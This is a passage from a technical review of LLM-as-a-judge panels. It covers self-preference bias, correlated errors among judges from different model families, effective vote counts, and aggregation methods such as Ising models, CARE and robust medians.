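The panel beat GPT-4 on all four datasets where both judged. The Arena Hard result rests on only nine models, which form 36 pairs. Based on Kendall's tau, a correlation calculated by counting pairs, the panel ordered 32 pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena, Haiku 31 and GPT-4 30.

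Running all three judges cost \$1.25 per million input tokens and \$4.25 per million output tokens, compared with \$10 and \$30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The panel was therefore seven to eight times cheaper, depending on how much text the judges wrote.

### Whether diversity explains the gain

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, each of the three small models agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, so the panel did not turn weak judges into a strong one on these tasks. Even a program that only checked whether the reference appeared word for word in the answer scored 0.651 on Natural Questions, ahead of GPT-4. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 brought in too much outside knowledge when it only had to match an answer to a reference.

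They tested this by telling GPT-4 not to overthink the task or worry about real-world facts. Its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, closing about 70% of the gap to the panel. The original prompt worked best on average across all the judges, while the new one suited GPT-4 in particular. With the new prompt, GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509 and the panel fell to 0.699, below both GPT-4 and Haiku (0.757). When each side uses its better prompt, the panel still leads by 0.763 to 0.725, but the prompt mattered about as much as the choice between one judge and three.

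The panel's lead over its best member was small. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.763 and Haiku's was 0.749, a difference of about four answers out of 688 if 70% of the answers were correct. The panel led by 0.004 on TriviaQA and scored slightly below its best member on the other three question sets. Some panels have gained more. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models checked whether summaries of patient records contained key facts. Their combined verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority verdict of seven physicians, well above any single model.

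A better argument for the three-judge panel is that its best member changed from one dataset to another, while the panel always came first or second. An evaluator without labels cannot know which judge to pick, and the panel removes the need to choose. In this case, though, Haiku alone would have done almost as well for less money. Its average kappa over the five question sets was 0.853, compared with 0.861 for the panel.

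None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mixing model families, because the panel also differed from GPT-4 in the number and size of its judges. Verga and colleagues did not test a panel of three judges from one family, such as three versions of one company's model or one model with three prompts, so their results cannot separate the benefit of different families from that of having three votes.

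Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran this control at Amazon in *SynthAVE*. Their judges checked whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. They used seven models from different developers with three prompts each, which made 21 judges. A panel of three different models with one prompt each was right on 91.8% of items, and a panel of one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges that shared a model and 0.34 between judges that did not. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three judges that share a model count as about 1.5 votes, and three that use different models count as about 1.8.

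The gain of 1.9 points may be somewhat too high. For 89% of items, the reference label was one the full panel of 21 had endorsed, usually with no human check. Judges from three families resemble that panel more closely than judges from one family do, so the labels probably favour the three-family panels. The choice of models also mattered much more than mixing families, since accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% across families.

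Other tests suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared random nine-judge panels with panels limited to one judge per developer. The limit made errors more varied on some tasks than on others. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had LLM judges predict which of two product versions would do better in a trial with real users. Splitting sixteen votes between two models, or between two prompts, gave no measurable improvement over sixteen votes from one judge. The two models seem to have come from the same developer, so this is weak evidence about mixing model families.

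### Bias towards a judge's own family

The case for using judges from several model families is stronger when the judges' developers also made some of the models being ranked. On the two multi-search datasets, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to a model with the accuracy human annotators assigned to it. Leniency distorts a ranking only when it differs between models, so they measured how much each judge's error varied from model to model. The standard deviation of the error was 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge.

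Some of this unevenness was self-preference. On Bamboogle, each model that also served as a judge scored itself higher than the other judges did. On Arena Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Chatbot Arena's users ranked it fourth. When judges from three model families decide by majority vote, a judge that favours models from its own family can decide the outcome only if the other two disagree. But combining judges also evens out errors unrelated to family, so not all of the fall from 6.1 to 2.2 comes from cancelling self-preference.

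*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated favouritism from answer quality by holding the judged model's family fixed and comparing judges from four open-weight families. Judges from every family favoured their own family's models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other panels picked a different winner than a panel balanced across the four families in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons.

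### Benchmarks with judges from several developers

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a mixed panel for this reason. It tests whether a model's long answer stays within a document supplied with the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and all three also competed on the leaderboard. Each judge approves an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support, and a model's score is the average of the three judges' approval rates. The judges also check whether the answer addresses the request at all, and an answer fails this check only if all three reject it.

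The averaging matters because the judges differed greatly in strictness. On the public questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 90% of its own answers, while GPT-4o approved 76% of those same answers. Since the same three judges score every model, a strict judge lowers all the scores and barely changes the ranking. Models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, and averaging across judges reduces this advantage without removing it.

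Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt separately by testing seven candidates on 402 human-labeled answers. People had found about 87% of these answers well supported, so a judge that approved everything would look accurate. The paper therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported answers. The judges scored between 69.7 and 71.5 out of 100. Even with its best prompt, Gemini approved 56% of the answers that people had rejected. There are no corresponding figures for the panel's combined verdict.

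The second version, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, averages only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Against 320 new human labels, the judges had macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2, but the paper again gives no score for the pair. For another test in the same suite, which compares short factual answers with a reference, Cheng and colleagues tried one verdict each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Three verdicts from Gemini alone ranked the models in the same order, so they kept the single judge for simplicity. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also tried judges from three developers, following FACTS Grounding. The majority vote often helped but sometimes did worse than one of its members, and the benchmark kept a single judge to save money.

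*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 35 medical benchmarks, uses a panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to grade the 13 benchmarks that require free-text answers. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of all nine ratings. To check the panel, clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the benchmarks. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians.

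The evidence is thin for Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the panel can stand in for clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the panel runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The comparison also favours the panel, because they compared it with the average of several clinicians, which is less noisy than the single clinicians used in the other figure. On the benchmark for writing clinical notes, the panel did worse than the clinicians, at 0.31 against 0.46. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference, reached 0.44 overall, almost the same as the panel.

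MedHELM's panel also lacks the low cost that made PoLL attractive. Judging one model's answers cost at least \$766 by an upper-bound estimate. For GPT-4o mini, that was about twenty times the cost of generating the answers.

Benchmark developers still use such panels in late 2026. *GPBam* (2026) grades German law exam essays with three open-weight judges from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to a computer break-in, averages the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its panel reached a weighted kappa of 0.94 with a security expert, while MedHELM's panel scored 0.47 on a closely related measure of agreement. Stronger judges may explain part of the difference. The task may also contribute, because SecRespond's judges award at most two or three points for each specific step, while MedHELM's rate general qualities such as clarity.

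## Nine judges from seven families

Benchmark developers mix judges from several companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested this in May 2026 with nine judges from seven model families. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine counted as only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and on three of four datasets the panel did worse than its best member.

### The judges and the items

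The panel had two judges from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), and one each from five other developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have since appeared in most of these families.

Three of the four datasets test natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it reads two observations and picks the hypothesis that better explains what happened between them. These are classification tasks rather than answer grading, but they offer a rare measure of how much people disagree, because a 2020 project called ChaosNLI collected 100 human labels for every item. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these datasets, split equally among low, medium and high human disagreement,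 and counted the most common human label as the right answer. The fourth dataset, 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, tests ordinary judging of answers.

### A simulated panel without shared errors

To measure how much the judges' overlapping errors reduce the panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated the same judges making errors independently. The simulation sorts the items into three groups by human disagreement. For each judge and group, it records how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is right. It then draws each judge's vote independently from these frequencies and takes the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for every item. The simulated judges make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates as the real ones, but their mistakes are no longer correlated, except that all of them may do worse on items that people disagree about.

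| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The shortfall is smaller on the easier datasets, where even a perfect panel could not have gained much.

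Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. About one in eleven unanimous verdicts was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had been independent. All nine judges missed the right label on 51 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But skipping human review whenever the panel is unanimous would let through far more mistakes than the number of judges suggests.

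The simulation does not explain why the judges fail on the same items. It adjusts only for how difficult items are for people, which accounts for 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI with three groups of items and 13.5% with ten. Some items may be easy for people but misleading for language models, which would make even otherwise unconnected judges look strongly correlated. An evaluator loses the same accuracy whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone trying to build better judges.

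### The best judge and the average judge

Kohli stresses that the panel never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points. That comparison is a fair test of whether voting adds accuracy, but an evaluator needs labels to know which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. An evaluator who chose Claude for MNLI because it led on SNLI would have been right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points less often than the panel. Picking one of the nine judges at random would have given an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel.

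Li and colleagues found similar results in September 2026 with 32 newer judges on the same three language-inference datasets. The majority vote scored 68.6% on MNLI, 86.5% on SNLI and 93.0% on AlphaNLI. It beat the average judge by 2.4 to 5.3 points on each dataset, but beat the best judge only on SNLI, by 1.2 points. Voting is therefore a reasonable default for an evaluator without labels, but one with labels should check the best judge alone before paying for the rest.

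Labels also allow the votes to be weighted. When Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, the panel gained at most 0.2 points. Dawid–Skene, which needs no labels, closed 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI, the best result for any of the stable methods. The figures in the table don't support Kohli's broad conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes. Following the best judge is itself a weighting scheme, with all the weight on one vote, and it closes 33% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 46% on SNLI. Weighting by accuracy favors the better judges only slightly. It gives a judge that is right 84% of the time only 1.2 times the vote of one that is right 70% of the time, while log-odds weights would give it about twice the vote.

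Some judges may have made the panel worse. On MNLI, accuracy rose when Kohli removed any one of six judges from the panel of nine. The largest gain, 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because it was the largest of nine results, this gain is weak evidence against Gemini in particular.

### Judges from the same and different families

The nine judges form 36 pairs, of which only two share a developer. On MNLI, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435. Pairs from different developers averaged 0.389, a difference of 0.047. On RewardBench the difference was 0.109. Two pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer precisely, but the other 34 show that judges from different developers can still make similar errors. The three most correlated pairs were Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and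 Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The least correlated pair was Gemini and Llama 4 Scout (0.161).

Kohli also formed a panel from the most accurate judge in each of the seven families. It counted as 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 over all possible panels of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges' tendency to fail on the same hard items. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because this panel left out only two of the nine judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and both were among the three whose removal lowered the count most. A panel with those two in place of the more accurate judges from their families would also have had one judge per family, and might have counted as more effective votes.

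Larger samples give steadier results. Li and colleagues tested a limit of one judge per developer, which raised a related measure of the variety of errors only from about 4.5 to 4.6 on two datasets, and not at all on the third. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, including 349 open models on HuggingFace's public leaderboard. When two of the leaderboard models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a base architecture about 8. On this leaderboard, common origins mattered more to the rate than accuracy did, the reverse of the result on Stanford's Helm. Open models are often built from one another, so two judges with different names may share a base.

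Pairing judges from different families can lower the correlation between their errors without much reducing how often both accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with small classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but joint acceptance of false claims was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families.

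The reason is that joint errors depend on error rates as well as on correlation. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept the same one is

$$p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 17% reduces it to 8.0%. If an evaluator chooses a noticeably weaker judge because it comes from a different family, the judge's extra errors can easily outweigh the benefit of a lower correlation.

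Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels, or setting the temperature to 0.5 made little difference to Kohli's panel. The nine judges still counted as 2.15 to 2.17 votes on MNLI. Asking them to reason step by step had a larger effect and made the panel worse. The average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the vote count fell to 1.94, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli takes this to mean that models that reason alike also amplify each other's errors. It is also possible that reasoning leads them all to read the sentences more strictly than most people do.

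### Several votes from one model

The simplest panel is one model asked the same question several times. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang audited such panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They sampled repeated verdicts at temperature 0.7, which lets the verdicts vary by chance, and compared the accuracy of the majority verdict with two predictions.

One prediction assumes independent votes. The other, called beta-binomial, gives each item its own probability $q$ that a vote on it is right. If $q$ were the same for every item, the votes would be independent. The more it varies, the more the votes on any one item resemble each other. Yang and colleagues let $q$ follow a beta distribution, whose mean is the single judge's accuracy $p$ and whose spread depends on the correlation $\rho$ between votes:

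$$q \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(ps,\,(1-p)s\bigr), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

If each vote on an item is right with probability $q$, the majority of three votes is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. Averaging this over all values of $q$ gives the predicted accuracy. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the majority of three independent votes would be right 84.4% of the time, and the majority of five 89.6%. With a correlation of 0.7 between votes, the predictions fall to 75.5% and 75.6%. At that correlation, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so the judge mostly repeats its first answer.

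The beta-binomial prediction matched the real juries more closely than the independence prediction did. On LLMBar, the independence prediction missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points and the beta-binomial prediction by 0.8. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs with human preferences, the misses were 9.3 and 0.4 points. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight of 419 items. Because this judge is right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43.1%. Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also fell short of independence.

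The correlations from several studies can now stand side by side.

| What the judges have in common | Average error correlation | Task and source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, repeated | 0.94–0.97 (Qwen3), 0.66–0.71 (MiniMax) | LLMBar, Yang and colleagues |
| Same model, different prompts | 0.53 | Product attributes, Scarinci and colleagues |
| Same developer, different models | 0.44 | MNLI, Kohli |
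| Different developers | 0.39 | MNLI, Kohli |
| Different developers | 0.34 | Product attributes, Scarinci and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, but they suggest that adding a second model helps much more than calling the first one again, and that who developed the second model matters less. By the formula for effective votes, five calls to one of the Qwen3 judges count as barely more than one vote, and five calls to a MiniMax judge count as about 1.3. Five different judges from Kohli's panel count as 1.96 on average.

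Repeated calls helped Lail and Markham's judges much more, partly because averaging broke ties between their scores. Such ties don't occur when a judge chooses between two answers.

### Shared mistakes or defensible readings

Kohli counts any answer other than the most common human label as an error. On some items that label is barely ahead of another, so judges that all choose the second label appear to share a mistake. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

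The newer judges add to this suspicion. The 32 models that Li and colleagues tested matched the most common human label on 66.0% of MNLI items on average, slightly less often than Kohli's older judges. If the remaining disagreements were plain mistakes, newer models should make fewer of them.

Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Any quirk in a human rating affects every model's deviation from it, so the human ratings may account for part of that correlation.

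Ambiguity does not explain everything. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes, and they did worst on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". They wrongly settled on it in about half of the 51 items, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

Human labels provide a benchmark, because people also find some items harder than others. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and calculated their effective number in the same way. The ten counted as 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These labels were independent once the item was fixed, so even ten judges with no common training would count as far fewer than ten votes. The nine models, at 2.2 to 2.5 votes, counted for roughly half as much as the ten people.

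Li and colleagues measure how well a panel reproduces the division of human opinion, rather than choosing a single right label. If a fraction $h_l$ of people chose label $l$, one randomly chosen person's answer has an expected squared error of $1 - \sum_l h_l^2$, and averaging the answers of $m$ people divides that error by $m$. On MNLI, one person's error averages about 0.454 and the 32-judge panel's is 0.197, so the panel does as well as 2.3 people (0.454 / 0.197). It matches 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Another of their measures, which compares only the variety of the deviations, gives 4.2 to 6.5 people. The estimate depends a good deal on the measure used, but all of these estimates are far below 32 people.

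### The ceiling of 2.6 votes and the effect of stronger models

Kohli writes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. But that limit, 1/φ on MNLI, holds only if added judges are as correlated as the first nine, and on AlphaNLI it is about 3.0. The choice of judges also matters, since the best seven of the nine counted as 2.22 votes on MNLI, slightly more than all nine together.

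So far, though, newer judges have been more alike. The 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They counted as 1.97 independent votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer on each dataset than Kohli's nine judges did. These counts imply average correlations between judges of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 in the older panel. Shared developers can explain little of the increase, because only 42 of the 496 pairs of judges came from the same developer.

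Kim and colleagues had already found that more accurate models share more errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They start from the probability $c_{\text{obs}}$ that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. They then subtract the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that one would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

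$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 60% to the correct answer on questions with four options. If their answers were independent, they would agree on the correct answer 36% of the time and on the same wrong answer 5.3% of the time, or 41.3% in total. If they actually agree 60% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.32. Unlike φ, $\kappa_p$ distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong answer from two that choose different wrong answers.

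Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity increased with accuracy on both test sets, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. They warn that this trend could undermine juries of language models, though they did not test any.

Goel and colleagues tested how similarity affects a single judge. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often when the same questions were multiple-choice (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy, probably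 because a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself. Excluding judges made by a model's own developer therefore does not remove the bias if the remaining judges make the same mistakes as the model.

Even with correlations this high, the choice of judges can matter more than their number. Together, the seven most accurate of the 32 newer judges scored 85.9% on SNLI. When Li and colleagues replaced the fourth and sixth best with the eleventh and twenty-ninth, the panel scored 88.6%, 3.3 points above the best single judge. They chose the replacements using the same items they scored the panel on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

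### What an average correlation can miss

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. The 21 judges that Scarinci and colleagues used to check product descriptions counted as about 2.6 votes, hardly more than Kohli's nine judges did, yet their majority vote beat every individual judge. Their agreement also seemed more reliable than that of Kohli's panel. An expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. Part of the difference arises because the labels depended partly on the panel, and because the expert saw only items on which the judges also agreed with the synthetic data's original label. But judges are also less likely to share a misreading when they check whether a text mentions a silver finish than when they decide whether one sentence implies another.

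A panel can also become more accurate while its effective number of votes stays about the same. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven LLM judges decide whether 3,241 programs were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of votes changed by −0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the replaced judge was chosen at random, and from 82.4% to 85.6% when the replaced judge was always one who had voted with the majority.

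The entire gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, because one changed vote cannot overturn a wider margin. With a random replacement, accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 points. An average correlation over all items gives these close votes no special weight.

The test results were also more accurate than the panel, at 87.6% on their own, so the gain does not prove that a different kind of evidence brought independent errors. To check, Shu simulated signals that were equally accurate but made their errors on random programs. These would have gained 14.6 points on the close votes, more than the real tests did. Like the judges, the real tests were wrong more often on the programs that divided the panel.

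## Aggregation rules for judges that share errors or break down

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli's nine judges lost to shared errors. Kohli also tried Markowitz weights, which come from portfolio theory and give less weight to judges whose errors overlap with other judges' errors. Markowitz weights recovered 20.6% of the lost accuracy on RewardBench, a gain of about 1.4 points, but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test any of the newer rules below.

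### Agreement as evidence

A weighted vote ignores whether particular judges agree with each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use this agreement or disagreement as evidence about the true label. In an example from their conference poster, three judges choose between labels 0 and 1. Judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the true label is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. On one item, judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. The majority vote is 1, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence for 0.

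To put numbers on this, suppose the two labels are equally common, each judge is right 60% of the time, and judge 1 errs independently of the others. Judges 2 and 3 vote as follows:

| True label | Both vote 0 | They disagree | Both vote 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 25% |

The votes in the example have probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 if the label is 0 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 if it is 1, so label 0 has a 68% chance of being right. A rule that assumes independence calculates 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 for label 0 and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 for label 1, and gives label 1 a 60% chance.

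Over all items, majority vote is right 64% of the time. A rule that chooses 0 whenever judges 2 and 3 agree, even if both vote 1, and chooses 1 whenever they disagree is right 80% of the time. Three independent judges with the same individual accuracy as these would reach only 64.8%. Dependence can therefore add information as well as remove it, and Kohli's simulated independent panel is not an upper limit on what a better rule could achieve.

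Balasubramanian and colleagues describe such panels with an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. If the true label is $y$ and judge $j$ votes $J_j$ (0 or 1), the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(J \mid Y=y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_j$ describes judge $j$'s own inclination to vote 1, and the coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together. Comparing the two labels gives the log-odds for label 1:

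$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} \bigl(W_{jk}^{(1)} - W_{jk}^{(0)}\bigr) J_j J_k.$$

If the couplings are the same for both labels, the last sum is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote with a threshold that accounts for the correlation. If the couplings differ, as in the three-judge example, the best rule also depends on which judges vote together.

Adding judges does not fix a rule that assumes their votes are independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a panel whose members lean towards 0 when the true label is 0 but vote as a bloc when it is 1. The bloc usually votes 1, but when it votes 0, the rule counts each vote as separate evidence and assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Adding judges makes the bloc larger but doesn't make its mistakes rarer. The best rule treats a large enough bloc of matching votes, whether 0s or 1s, as a sign that the label is 1,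 and its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows.

The damage can also be small. In another of their examples, a rule that assumes independence gives label 1 a 96.8% chance for one set of votes, when the true figure is 3.8%. But that set of votes comes up on only one item in 400. Over all items, the rule is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best rule.

The gains were larger on real data. Ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues used expectation–maximisation, without any labels, to fit every rule except the equal vote.

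| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points on each task. Only part of its advantage over equal votes comes from modelling dependence. On the summary task, about half the summaries were inaccurate, so equal votes did little better than guessing. The weighted vote estimates each judge's error rate separately for accurate and inaccurate summaries, and this alone accounts for over 70% of the Ising model's gain over equal votes on that task.

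The judges' couplings were nearly four times as strong on accurate summaries as on inaccurate ones, yet using separate couplings for the two groups did not help, probably because the model had to estimate about 110 numbers from only 1,000 summaries. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which usually beat Kohli's panel.

### Separating quality from a shared bias

Judges may also err together because the same irrelevant feature sways them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a feature a confounder. Suppose one judge gives long answers one extra point and another gives them two. Averaging the scores leaves a bonus of 1.5 points, but doubling the first judge's score and subtracting the second's removes the bonus. An evaluator does not know these bonuses in advance, so CARE infers the effects of confounders from how the judges' scores vary together.

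CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related once all the other judges' scores are held fixed. It splits this matrix into two parts, $\Theta = S - L$. The matrix $S$ is mostly zeros and records direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ contains a few broad patterns, which represent hidden factors that affect many judges' scores at once. For numerical ratings, CARE-SVD treats the strongest pattern in $L$ as quality and uses the weights in that pattern to combine the scores. For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then recovers the factors from how the three groups' scores vary together.

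CARE needs no labels, but it assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If all of them gave long answers the same bonus, their scores alone could not separate length from quality. If length moved the scores more than quality did, CARE-SVD would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this assumption is doubtful.

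The experiments used panels of 11 to 20 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on twelve datasets. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six rating datasets. The headline 26.8% reduction in error (25% in the earlier version, *From Many Voices to One* (2025)) is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback. Majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical ratings, and CARE-SVD reduced error by only 9% relative to the plain average on the same data. Compared with the best competing method on each dataset, CARE-SVD cut error by 3% to 25%.

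CARE-Tensor beat every competing method on five of the six datasets with two-way choices, with its largest lead on summaries (81.4% against 71.8%). CARE-SVD was less dependable on these six datasets. On SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit users, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority vote. Dawid–Skene scored about 55% on two safety datasets where majority vote scored 70%, as one would expect if it treated shared errors as evidence of reliability.

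CARE-Tensor also made panels less likely to accept empty answers. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of a stock phrase such as "Thought process:", even when they are given the correct answer. Majority vote accepted that phrase 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did, but CARE-Tensor still accepted "Step by step" 39% of the time.

Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit as ordinary weights, because judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. But a confounder need not be confined to one family. A preference for long answers, for example, could affect every family to a different degree. Kohli's wider argument against weighting also does not apply to the Ising model with separate couplings, because that rule is not a weighted vote. However, neither Balasubramanian and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues used Kohli's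 datasets, so it is unknown how much of that shortfall their methods would close.

### One broken judge

Suppose four judges score an answer 7, 8, 7 and 1, and the 1 comes from a malfunctioning judge. The mean is 5.75, although the three working judges average 7.33. If the software misread the fourth reply as −1,000, the mean would be −244.5. The median is 7 in both cases.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove in *ROPOLL* that if a broken judge can return any number, the bias of the mean has no upper limit, however many judges the panel has. In practice, rating scales limit this bias, provided that the software rejects scores outside the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, one broken judge in four can shift the mean by at most 2.25 points.

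Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, which also works when each judge rates several qualities at once. Each judge's ratings $y_i$ are then a point in space, and the panel's verdict is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - y_i \rVert.$$

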